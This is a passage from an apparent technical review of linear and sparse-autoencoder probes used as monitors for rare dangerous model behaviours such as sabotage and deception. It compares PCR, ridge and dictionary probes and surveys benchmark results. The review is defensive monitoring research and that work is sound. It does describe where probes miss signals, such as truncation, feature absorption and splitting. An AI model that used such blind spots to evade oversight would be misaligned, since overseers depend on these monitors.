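A component with 4 times the variance of another now has a 0.30 chance of predicting better. The chance is 0.06 for a ratio of 100 and 0.006 for a ratio of 10,000. This calculation is almost exact if the class is rare, because the class then hardly affects the covariance matrix, and a random θ stays unrelated to that matrix. A common class would pull one of the components toward θ, which would improve the odds of the leading components.

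So two assumptions that both seem to express no prior knowledge lead to opposite advice. With class labels, the leading components predict better only if the typical squared difference between classes along a component grows faster than the component's variance.

Ni's assumption is believable for a broad target. Requests for help with weapons differ from other requests in subject, vocabulary and tone, all of which vary a great deal in any large body of text. The assumption is less believable for a target that researchers have carefully isolated, as Bajwa and Poesio did with their identically worded honest and deceptive examples. The remaining difference between such examples is less likely to lie along directions of high variance. Ni's assumption therefore probably applies less well to dangerous behaviors that are more precisely defined.

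### The least favorable outcome

Hall and Yang (2010), in *Ordering and selecting components in multivariate or functional data linear prediction*, defended using the leading components without assuming a random direction. They used a minimax argument, meaning they chose the method whose worst possible result is least bad.

A simplified version of Hall and Yang's result follows from the error added by truncation, Σ λₖγₖ² over the dropped components. Suppose an analyst knows nothing about β except that its length is at most B. In the worst case, β points entirely along the dropped component with the largest variance, and the added error is B² times that variance. Keeping the m components with the largest variances therefore minimizes the worst-case error for a given m. The full result holds at every sample size, whereas many results in this area hold only in the limit of large samples.

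When the outcome is y = x₁ − x₂, dropping the second component adds 0.08 to the error, which is the whole signal. If the outcome were the sum x₁ + x₂, dropping the first component would add 1.96 × 2 = 3.92. Keeping the first component is therefore the right choice by the minimax standard, which compares worst-case errors.

The standard is a poor fit for rare dangers because it counts absolute error. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, the label has a variance of about 0.0001. A monitor that never raises an alarm predicts that label with a mean squared error of 0.0001, which looks excellent. A bound on absolute error must be far below 0.0001 to be evidence that the monitor catches dangerous cases.

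Hall and Yang also justified choosing the number of components by cross-validation. The analyst learns the components without labels, then fits the regression with different numbers of leading components on part of the labelled data and keeps the number that best predicts the rest. In large samples, this achieves the lowest squared error possible with any number of leading components.

### The damage comes from truncation

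Wentzell and Vega Montoto (2003), in *Comparison of principal components regression and partial least squares regression*, simulated chemical mixtures with many ingredients and predicted concentrations from the spectra with PCR and PLS. They varied the noise, the number of ingredients, the overlap between spectra, the distribution of concentrations and the number of calibration samples. The two methods showed no significant difference in prediction error except when the number of components was artificially capped. PLS almost always needed fewer components, but this did not appear to improve its predictions.

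This fits the algebra, in which PCR loses nothing until it drops components. PLS puts the useful directions earlier, so a cap on the number of components hurts it less. A monitor built on a small, fixed number of unlabelled directions has the same limitation as capped PCR, but one that can keep adding directions as long as they improve its predictions does not.

Truncation can still reduce prediction error. In linear regression, keeping a component adds σ²/n to the expected squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome and n is the number of labelled examples, while dropping it adds λₖγₖ². Keeping a component therefore reduces the expected error only if λₖγₖ² exceeds σ²/n. For example, if noise of variance 1 is added to y = x₁ − x₂, the second component has a signal of 0.08, so estimating it from 12 or fewer examples increases the expected error.

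Ridge regression faces the same trade-off but makes no sharp cut. With a penalty of strength λ, it multiplies the least-squares coefficient on component k by

λₖ / (λₖ + λ)

This factor is close to 1 when the component's variance is well above λ and close to 0 when it is well below. In *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011) compared ridge with a version of PCR that drops every component whose variance is below λ. They proved that PCR's expected excess error on the training inputs is at most four times that of ridge, whatever the true coefficients are.

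The proof compares the errors of PCR and ridge on each component. If λₖ ≥ λ, PCR keeps the component, and its error from noise is σ²/n. Ridge multiplies the coefficient by at least one half, so its error from noise is at least a quarter of that. If λₖ < λ, PCR drops the component, and its error is the whole signal, λₖγₖ². Ridge shrinks the coefficient by more than half, so it loses more than a quarter of the signal.

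The bound covers outcomes that lie entirely in the last component, and in that case it is as informative about ridge as about PCR. Ridge never discards a direction outright, but in the two-input example with λ = 0.36, it would keep 84% of the coefficient on the first component and only 10% of the coefficient on the second. The usual penalty on a direct probe, λ‖w‖², has a similar effect in logistic regression. A direct probe trained on few examples with a strong penalty therefore has much of PCR's bias toward high-variance directions, even though its developers never chose a basis. The bias weakens as they relax the penalty, which they can do when they have more labels.

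No such bound holds in the other direction. Dhillon and colleagues construct a problem in which one strong component carries all the signal and 1,000 weaker ones carry none. In one setting, PCR's excess error is 1, while ridge's is above 10 for every λ. A small λ lets in noise from the 1,000 useless components, and a large λ shrinks the useful coefficient too much.

Frank and Friedman (1993), in *A Statistical View of Some Chemometrics Regression Tools*, had already argued that ridge, PCR and PLS are similar in that all three shrink the least-squares solution away from directions in which the inputs vary little. In their simulations the three performed similarly, with a slight advantage for ridge, and did much better than ordinary least squares when the inputs were highly correlated. They attributed this shared preference to an assumption that Ni also makes, that the coefficient vector is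 equally likely to point in any direction.

### What it costs to choose directions by their labels

A direction chosen with the outcome in view also reflects the accidents of the examples. Take activations with 4,096 entries, each with variance 1 within both classes, and class means that lie 5 standard deviations apart. In the ideal direction the AUC would be 0.9998. Now estimate the difference vector from 10 positive and 10 negative examples. Each entry of the estimate has an error variance of 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2, so the squared length of the whole error is about 4,096 × 0.2 ≈ 819. The squared length of the true difference is 25. Along the estimated direction the classes are only

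25 / √(25 + 819) ≈ 0.86

standard deviations apart, for an AUC of about 0.73. On the 20 training examples themselves, the same direction would separate the classes perfectly or nearly so.

Suppose next that someone uses unlabelled text to choose 50 directions, and that these happen to contain 80% of the squared class difference. Using only these directions reduces the signal from 25 to 20, but it reduces the error much more, from 819 to 50 × 0.2 = 10. The classes are now 20/√30 ≈ 3.7 standard deviations apart, and the AUC is about 0.995. This improvement depends on the directions containing so much of the squared difference. Fifty directions picked at random would contain about 1.2% of it and give an AUC of about 0.53.

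In a well-known example from face recognition, *PCA versus LDA* (Martinez and Kak, 2001) reported that principal component analysis often had a better recognition rate than linear discriminant analysis when there were only two training photographs per person. Its performance also depended less on which photographs were in the training set. These results questioned the general belief that discriminant analysis must be better for recognition because it picks directions that separate the classes. With a larger and more representative training set, discriminant analysis did better.

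Jiang, who works on pattern recognition, attributes the problem to optimizing for the features that best separate the classes in the training set, when a recognition system needs those that best separate them in the whole population. The two differ most when there are few examples and many directions to choose from. A basis learned without labels cannot overfit them, although it can still fit chance patterns in the unlabelled data.

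### Components estimated from a finite sample

That last problem is serious when the number of examples is comparable to the number of inputs. The components that an analyst computes from a sample can then be far from those of the population. Green and Romanov study it in a simple model where one direction has variance τ, all others have variance 1, and the outcome depends only on the first. Let γ, without a subscript, be the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. If

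τ ≤ 1 + √γ

then in the limit of large data sets the first component of the sample is uncorrelated with the direction that matters. With 4,096 inputs and 1,024 examples, γ is 4 and the threshold is 3. Even a direction with twice the variance of every other one leaves no trace in the first sample component.

Green and Romanov assume that the analyst finds the components and fits the regression on the same examples, but builders of monitors can find the components using unlabelled activations, which are plentiful, and save the scarce labelled ones for the regression. With a million independent activations, γ is about 0.004 and the threshold drops to 1.064. For τ = 2, the squared cosine of the angle between the first sample component and the true direction is then about 0.99. Activations from the same conversation are not independent, so the effective number is smaller than the count of tokens,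 but collecting more text takes little work compared with labelling it. An unlabelled basis thus has a statistical advantage if it is learned from far more data than the probe.

Green and Romanov place their conclusions between those of Mosteller and Tukey and those of Jolliffe. In their model the outcome depends entirely on the leading component of the population, which should be ideal for PCR. Even so, it can be best to keep only the first sample component, all of them, or some fraction in between, depending on the noise and on how much the leading direction stands out. The lower components matter because, although each is almost uncorrelated with the true direction, a large group of them together can capture a noticeable part of it. Green and Romanov warn that the common practice of plotting the variances in order and dropping every component after the curve flattens can hurt predictions.

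Principal component regression predicts better than ridge regression when one direction in the inputs has much more variance than the rest and carries the signal, but a well-tuned ridge regression always predicts better when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

In the most favorable case in their study, the inputs are noisy measurements of a smaller number of hidden factors, which also determine the outcome. Adding inputs then lowers the error of well-tuned PCR, and with enough inputs the best number of components equals the number of factors. Smith and Artigue's warning that many inputs magnify PCR's failings therefore does not apply when the extra inputs measure the same factors that determine the outcome. Language models may be far from this case. If the superposition hypothesis is right, no small set of perpendicular components can give each concept its own direction.

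## What a sparse dictionary keeps and what it loses

Principal component analysis and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) solve related problems. *Position* (2025), a paper in favor of using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, notes that principal components minimize the reconstruction error if the encoder and decoder are both linear. An SAE has a nonlinear encoder and far more latents than the activation has entries, and it does not rank its directions by variance.

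These differences can help detect rare dangers. In the earlier example of a rare class, the dangerous activations lay 10 standard deviations from the harmless ones but barely affected a ranking by variance. An SAE's encoder can set a latent to zero below a threshold, and a threshold midway between the two classes would separate them almost perfectly.

An SAE can therefore represent a rare danger that principal component analysis would miss. But the training objective doesn't include the danger, so a latent for it is useful in training only to the extent that it improves the reconstruction.

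### The cost of leaving out a rare concept

Suppose that a concept adds a vector of length a to the activation on a share p of all tokens, in a direction that no other concept uses. If the dictionary has no latent for it, the squared error on each of those tokens rises by a². Averaged over all tokens, the cost is

p × a²

For small p, this is also the variance that a rare class adds to the covariance matrix.

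Leaving out a rare, strong concept with p = 1 in 10 million and a² = 100 adds 0.00001 to the expected reconstruction error. Leaving out a common, weak concept with p = 1 in 1,000 and a² = 4 adds 0.004, which is 400 times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training favors the common one, even if it is a punctuation habit and the rare one is an attempt at sabotage.

The penalty on activity slightly changes this calculation. On a token with the concept, the best activity f minimizes (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. The latent therefore reduces the loss by p(a − λ/2)² on average. With λ = 1, the ratio between the two concepts falls from 400 to about 250. A concept with a below λ/2 gets no latent, however common it is.

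In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat training as dividing a fixed number of latents among concepts. If every concept is a single direction and all are equally strong, the best solution gives one latent to each concept, starting with the most frequent, until the latents run out. A larger dictionary therefore covers more of the rare concepts.

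A dictionary can miss more concepts if some common ones vary continuously, for example around a circle. An SAE can keep dividing the circle into shorter arcs, each with its own latent, and every extra latent reduces the error a little. In a simulation where one concept varied this way, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real SAEs behave this way. When they also let the concept's strength vary, extra latents for it soon stopped helping their small test SAEs, so the problem may be mild in practice.

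### How often a concept must occur

The best-known measurement dates from 2024. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and estimated how often each name occurred in the SAE's training data. They then checked whether any of the latents most active on the name were specific to it. In all three of their dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of its own latent at a frequency slightly below

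1 / (number of live latents)

A live latent is one that was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were not live, leaving 12 million that were. A concept therefore had an even chance of having a latent if its frequency was slightly below one in 12 million tokens. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens to have a similar chance, the dictionary would need about a billion live latents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them.

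These counts cover names, but few dangers correspond to a name. Text that mentions sabotage is much more common than text in which a model commits it, so a latent for the topic could appear long before one for the act. The SAE's training data also closely resembled Sonnet's, so the experiment could not show whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's data or in Sonnet's matters. If the frequency in the SAE's data matters, developers can raise p by adding relevant text.

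A dictionary can keep information about a concept even when it has no single latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A probe could combine them, but a person looking for a "New York City" latent would find nothing.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) later supported the link with frequency and gave it a theoretical basis in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are sums of a few concept directions out of a very large set. Under this assumption, they prove that a well-trained dictionary of m latents recovers every concept whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all concepts outside the m most common. If frequency falls as the inverse square of a concept's rank, the number of concepts guaranteed to be recovered grows only as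 the square root of m. In their simulations, dictionaries recovered many more concepts than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with a median of 1% for principal components. A dictionary therefore depends much less on its training text than principal components do. However, the directions that recur are mostly the common ones, so this stability gives little assurance that a dictionary will capture a rare danger.

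Better training may recover more of the rare concepts. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests a new method, BeFOND, on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known concepts. BeFOND recovered more concepts than improved versions of standard SAEs in each fifth of the frequency range, including the rarest. That breakdown comes from one random seed.

### Reconstruction errors with a pattern

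A dictionary can also lose part of a common concept, because its reconstruction is only approximate. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that the error x − x̂ is partly predictable from the activation, which random noise would not be. For public SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models, a linear function of the activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length. They concluded that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

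A direct probe has access to those subspaces, unlike a dictionary probe. The regressions involved no dangerous behavior, so they don't show whether those subspaces contain anything a monitor needs. It is also unclear whether larger dictionaries would help. Larger SAEs had trouble with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, the share of variance that neither the SAE nor the linear function could explain stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew.

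The size of the error is a poor guide to its consequences. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active latents and yet preserve different predictions. He also considers what would change if the reconstruction aimed to preserve the predictions of ridge regression, with no preference among possible targets. For a plain low-rank reconstruction, the cost of dropping component k changes from its variance λₖ to

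(λₖ / (λₖ + λ))²

where λ is now the ridge penalty. This is the square of ridge regression's shrinkage factor. It levels off near 1 for large components but still rises with λₖ, so the order in which components are worth keeping is the same as in principal component analysis. To change that order, someone has to specify which targets matter more.

A sparse dictionary is not a low-rank reconstruction, and Deshpande found some room to improve its training. He added a term to the SAE training loss that penalizes differences between ridge predictions from the activation x and from its reconstruction x̂ for random targets. In three pairs of runs on GPT-2, this reduced the differences by about 11% without worsening the reconstruction. But on Pythia-160M, another small model, probes limited to five latents had a slightly lower AUC (by 0.004) with the added term, so preserving information in the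 reconstruction does not necessarily concentrate it in a few latents.

Limiting the number of active latents also loses information. Tillman and Mossing judged that keeping only 64 SAE latents per token destroyed some of the information they needed, so they trained their probes on the encoder's values before the cut, eᵢ·x + cᵢ. These values are linear in the activation, so a linear probe on them is a direct probe in different coordinates, biased toward directions that the SAE has learned.

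### General latents with arbitrary exceptions

Sparsity can also distort latents that a dictionary does learn. Suppose a general concept has direction g, a specific one has direction s, and the specific concept never occurs without the general one. Let g and s be orthogonal unit vectors. When both concepts are present with strength 1, the SAE can use two latents, for a total activity of 2. It can also use a single latent with direction (g + s)/√2, which produces the same sum with an activity of √2 ≈ 1.41. The sparsity penalty favors the single latent, and the general latent then stays off whenever the specific concept is present.

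Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They first produced it in a toy model with four concepts. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one concept occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE encoded part of the general concept in the specific concept's latent.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to respond to words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with that of a probe for initial S, but the latent was about five times as active as the general one usually was, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. After they removed the component along the probe's direction from the "short"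 latent, switching that latent off no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. No SAE matched a logistic regression on the raw activations. Their measure counts only cases where the general latent is completely off and one other latent clearly takes its place, so it probably underestimates absorption. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several latents share the absorbed concept.

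Absorption is a serious problem for monitors that rely on a latent's description. A general latent for deception might not activate on one kind of deception that has its own latent. Someone reading the passages that most activate the general latent would not see this gap.

Peng and colleagues found large gaps in dictionaries for Google's Gemini embedding model. In a dictionary of 512 latents, the latent for the prefix "a" was active on 96% of inputs with the prefix "ab", but in a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding latent was active on only 24% of them, and a separate "ab" latent was active on 87%. Detection of the general prefix improved again in much larger dictionaries. The drop in detection also disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries more active latents per input, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents causes much of the drop, at least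 in embedding models.

Absorption does not seem to affect rare concepts more than common ones. *C²R* (2026) introduces a training penalty that discourages splitting and absorption, and tests it on the 26 letters in Gemma-2-2B. The rare initial letters Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, similar to or lower than those of common letters such as C and S.

Matryoshka SAEs are another attempted remedy. Their training requires the first few latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested several designs on synthetic activations with 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true concepts best, although their reconstructions were poor. Another design, matching pursuit,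 reconstructed activations well without learning the true concepts.

In a synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three autoencoder designs, including Matryoshka, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true concepts. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that individual latents correspond to concepts, though it is more relevant to a probe that uses the whole reconstruction.

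### One concept over several latents

A concept can also split into several narrower latents. One San Francisco latent in Anthropic's smallest Sonnet dictionary corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The typical split is smaller. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, uses earlier measurements to put the average at 1.5 to 3 latents per concept.

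Splitting a feature across several latents need not lose information. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for a lowercase l, and a probe can use both. Splitting becomes a problem when latents are selected one at a time. If the feature for a danger has an average activation of a on positive examples and splits evenly over m latents, each has a mean difference Δᵢ of only a/m. These latents may then rank below an unrelated one that happens to differ between the classes. A probe limited to one of the m latents would catch only about 1/m of the cases.

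Some information may be easy to read from the activation even if the dictionary has no suitable latent for it. In the 2026 physics study *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, a linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a neutrino with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's validation tests for the same task.

### Very large activations

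Language models produce a few extremely large activation values, often on the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values can put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a model's middle layers along the first principal component. An SAE can then achieve a very low squared error by reconstructing this component well, even if it reconstructs the rest poorly.

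If the first component holds a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside the first component ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w₁)

For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. On tokens with massive activations, SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents on the dominant component.

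The latents that rebuild this component also vary from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. Choosing latents for a monitor by this ranking would therefore mostly select ones specific to a single training run.

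Their remedy is to remove the first component before training and add it back to the output afterwards. This reduced the error outside the component by between 0.8% and 33.9%, depending on the model, and made the top latents much more reproducible. But it changed the detection accuracy of probes on 20 latents by less than one percentage point in every model, averaged over four tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain a large shortfall of dictionary probes on tasks like these.

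Many published dictionaries largely avoid the problem. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the unexplained share outside the first component was typically only 2% to 5% higher than the total unexplained share. OpenAI's difference is small because it rescales every activation before encoding it. But for Gemma Scope 2, a newer set from Google, the unexplained share outside the first component was about twice the total.

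### Comparing three probes

Any of these faults could explain why a dictionary probe does worse than a direct probe. An experimenter can narrow them down by fitting one probe on the raw activations x, one on the full reconstruction x̂, and one on the selected latents, with the same labelled examples and pooling rule for all three. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the benchmark paper SAEGuardBench have measured some of the gaps between these probes.

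If the probe on x̂ does clearly worse than the probe on x, the SAE has lost information about the danger. A second probe, fitted to the error x − x̂, can check this because it should detect the danger if the missing signal is there. The loss may occur because the dictionary lacks the necessary direction or because the encoder fails to activate a latent that exists. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) separates these cases by keeping the SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with a search for the best sparse combination of latents for each activation. If the search restores the signal, the encoder caused the loss.

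If the probe on x̂ matches the probe on x but the selected latents do worse, the signal has survived and the selection has missed part of it. Any linear probe w on the reconstruction can be rewritten as a probe on all the latents:

w·x̂ = w·b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (w·dᵢ)

The full set of latents therefore contains everything that the probe on x̂ uses. Adding latents to the selection shows how widely the signal is spread across them. A sharp improvement after two or three latents suggests splitting, while a slow improvement as many specific latents are added suggests absorption. A poor ranking of the latents can also cause slow improvement, so it helps to try more than one way of choosing them.

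This second gap can exist even when reconstruction is perfect. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows that rotating a linear autoencoder's latents and decoder together leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Suppose a danger shifts one latent by 3, and this latent has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Another latent, independent of the first, has a standard deviation of 3 and is unrelated to the danger. The first latent alone gives an AUC of 0.98. After a 45-degree rotation, a probe on both latents still achieves 0.98, but either latent alone gives only 0.75.

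The selected latents can also do better than the raw activations. In that case the direct probe has probably overfitted its labels, and restricting the choice of directions has helped, as in the earlier example with 50 directions and 20 labelled examples.

These interpretations hold only if the experimenter refits each probe and tunes its penalty separately. A probe trained on x and applied unchanged to x̂ can fail because the SAE has shrunk the signal, even if a refitted probe would recover it. Interpreting a small gap also requires several SAEs trained from different random seeds, since another run may split or absorb the same concept differently.

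## Dictionary probes and direct probes on the same labelled tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues compared dictionary probes with probes trained on raw activations across 113 yes-or-no tasks. They hoped to find conditions in which a dictionary's recognizable concepts make up for the information it loses. The tasks range from ones that are easy for a language model, such as spotting spam or identifying Python code, to hard ones, such as guessing whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. A few concern toxic or hateful text, but none involves misbehavior by the model itself.

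For each task, they took last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and trained probes on up to 1,024 examples. The dictionary probes used the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean difference Δᵢ, taken from public dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. They compared these probes with five methods that work on raw activations: logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, principal component regression (PCR), nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

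### The quiver of arrows

Anyone who tries two kinds of probe on 113 tasks will see each of them win some tasks by luck. Wins are useful only to someone who can tell beforehand which probe to use. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore devised a test they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each available method is an arrow. They trained all five baselines, picked the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they added the dictionary probes to the quiver and repeated the procedure:

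gain = test AUC of the pick from the larger quiver − test AUC of the pick from the baselines alone

With plentiful data and balanced classes, the procedure picked a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly.

An extra probe to choose from can do harm because validation scores are noisy. On a validation set of about 205 examples, a fifth of 1,024, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Part of that error cancels when two probes are scored on the same examples, but a slightly worse probe can still score higher. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several dictionary probes at once creates more chances for this to happen. The selection step does not explain the result, though, because the dictionary probes also lost when the researchers compared test scores directly, beating the baselines on 2.2% of datasets.

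Scores rose with the number of latents the probe used on almost every task, mostly smoothly. Dictionaries with more active latents per token also gave better probes, while dictionary size hardly mattered. Both results would fit a signal spread over many latents, with the probe improving as the dictionary preserved more of the activation. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports a similar rise on the same 113 tasks with a smaller model. Probes on one of its dictionaries averaged an AUC of 0.79 with one latent and 0.86 with five.

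### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and changed data

Nobody expected dictionary probes to win with 1,024 clean examples. The harder conditions were the real test.

Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, in a separate experiment, the share of positives from 5% to 95%. Adding dictionary probes to the candidate methods did not improve average test AUC at any setting in either experiment. The selection procedure did pick them more often, for up to 40 datasets. But with very few examples, many methods tie with a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke these ties in favor of dictionary probes. Even the lowest share of positives, 5%, is far above the base rate of most dangers.

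To test label noise, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels. This made the validation labels wrong too, so the researchers could not use them to choose a probe and instead compared logistic regression with one fixed dictionary probe. The dictionary probe performed better in many individual settings but worse on average.

They also tested eight tasks on inputs that differed from the training data, such as text in another language or names of cartoon characters instead of historical figures. Logistic regression generalized better overall. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all.

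To test whether the probes had relied on irrelevant latents that happened to fit the training data, the researchers had a language model rank eight latents by their descriptions and removed the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on changed inputs by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but pruning failed on a third task. These gains were much smaller than the AUC lost when the inputs changed. On the "living room" task, the language model ranked one latent last because its description mentioned laboratory equipment, but that latent had the best AUC on French text.

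Replication on Llama-3.1-8B produced the same result with plentiful, scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data, except on a few tasks where the dictionary probe did clearly better. Across eight dictionary designs released over about two years, newer designs tended to score higher, but the improvement was not statistically significant. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) treats results like these as a sign that the usual quality measures for dictionaries overstate their practical value.

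### Principal components among the baselines

One of the five baselines was principal component regression (PCR), with an unpenalized logistic regression fitted to the retained components. The number of components was chosen using validation data, up to a maximum of 100 out of about 3,500.

According to the appendix, penalized logistic regression on the full activations most often had the highest test AUC of the five methods. PCR came first less often, but the appendix's count of first places doesn't measure how far behind it was. PCR also caps the number of directions, while the penalty in logistic regression only shrinks their weights. With up to 1,024 labelled examples, many of the directions beyond the first 100 might have been worth estimating.

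Kantamneni and colleagues also used principal components in a second, cruder way. On 60 of the tasks, they reduced every token's activation to its top 20 components, concatenated the results, and fitted a logistic regression. The AUC for detecting spam was 0.999, the same as with the full activation of the last token, and clickbait detection also did as well as with the full activation. But the AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.541 for judging physical common sense, and from 0.856 to 0.551 for recognizing that one sentence neither follows from another nor contradicts it.

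Spam and clickbait differ from other text in vocabulary and tone, which vary a lot. The other two tasks depend on a relation between parts of the text, which need not produce much variance. This fits the earlier conclusion that leading components suit broad targets better than narrow ones. The format may explain some of the loss, because stringing tokens together puts the same word in a different position in each prompt.

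### How a positive result turned negative

Kantamneni and Engels had first reached the opposite conclusion. In a post written after a two-week research sprint, they reported results on more than 60 datasets and recommended dictionary probes when data is scarce or mislabelled. The dictionary probe beat the best baseline 27% of the time across all training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels wrong, it beat logistic regression on more than 40% of datasets, and with more wrong labels it did so on over 60%.

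The dictionary probes won in 27% of cases and the baselines won or tied in the rest, so the result did not show a general advantage for dictionary probes. The post also noted that the dictionary probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when there were few examples. The authors used test data to select both the baselines and the dictionary, which gave each side an unfair advantage. They picked the best baseline by its test score and the dictionary by how often it beat the baselines. The quiver test removed both problems.

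The post now has a correction at the top. In a later post, Subhash and Josh wrote that promising results for dictionaries kept disappearing throughout the work once they built stronger baselines.

The clearest example of a weak baseline involved pooling. When the dictionary probe could use each latent's maximum activity over all tokens, its win rate against baselines that used only the last token rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The win rate fell to 8.7% once the researchers added a direct probe with attention pooling and used validation data to choose between the pooled and last-token versions. They suspected that a weak baseline also explained Anthropic's earlier, slightly positive result. That baseline took the maximum of each raw activation entry over the tokens, but a single entry usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum has little meaning either.

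### OpenAI's comparison with asking the model

Tillman and Mossing's results on OpenAI's GPT-4o were more favorable to dictionary probes. They tested four tasks: detecting harassment and detecting violence in passages labelled by experts, predicting whether the model's answers to obscure factual questions were correct, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Their dictionary probe took each latent's maximum over the tokens and used the 1,000 latents with the largest mean differences.

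They compared it with a direct probe on the last token and with two methods that use more computation when the monitor runs. The first prompts the model with a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and compares the scores the model gives to "Yes" and "No". The second, which they call prompted probing, uses the same question but trains a direct probe on the final token's activation instead of using the model's answer.

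Prompted probing needed the fewest labelled examples. The dictionary probe generally beat the plain direct probe and matched prompted probing when data were plentiful. Asking the model was a good choice when there was no training data, but every probe could beat it given enough examples. All the probes were far better than asking at detecting wrong factual answers, perhaps because the questions had been selected to be hard for GPT-4o. On film reviews with few examples, the dictionary probe did worse than the direct probe. Reading only the last token closed most of this gap, so Tillman and Mossing attributed it to the pooling rather than the dictionary.

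The methods differ in the computation they require. The dictionary was trained on 136 billion tokens of general text and another 7.7 billion from conversations, though one dictionary can serve many monitors. It takes little compute to run because it applies the same fixed threshold to every latent, which lets the monitor compute only the 1,000 it uses. Asking the model a question gives it extra text to process. If the question comes before the passage, the model must process the whole passage again for each kind of danger. For a 2,000-token passage and ten 40-token questions, that makes 20,400 tokens. If the questions come after the passage, the model processes the passage only once, for a total of 2,400 tokens. Putting the question last reduced accuracy only slightly.

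Tillman and Mossing recommend asking the model when computation is plentiful but labels are lacking, and prompted probing when both are available. They recommend dictionary probes when training can use a lot of computation but running the probe cannot, and consider a plain direct probe reasonable when both must use little. They add that, anecdotally, a much smaller model fine-tuned on a larger dataset matched or slightly beat their best methods for harassment and violence. In two of four tests on a different language or format, the dictionary probe generalized worse than a direct probe with the same score on familiar data.

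This positive result is compatible with the negative one from the 113 tasks. The direct probe that did worse in the OpenAI study used only one token, while the dictionary probe used all of them. Taking the maximum of raw activations did not help the direct probe, but Tillman and Mossing did not try attention pooling, the baseline that had removed much of the dictionary's advantage on Gemma. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against attributing every such disagreement to pooling, since studies also differ in how they select latents and which classifiers they train. The two results compared here also came from different models, dictionaries and tasks.

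### One latent against one labelled direction

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detectors that are each essentially a single direction. They took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of latents in Gemma dictionaries and had a language model write texts that did or did not express each one. Each concept had 144 training examples, and the test texts included difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense. The table gives the mean AUC over two layers in each of two Gemma models.

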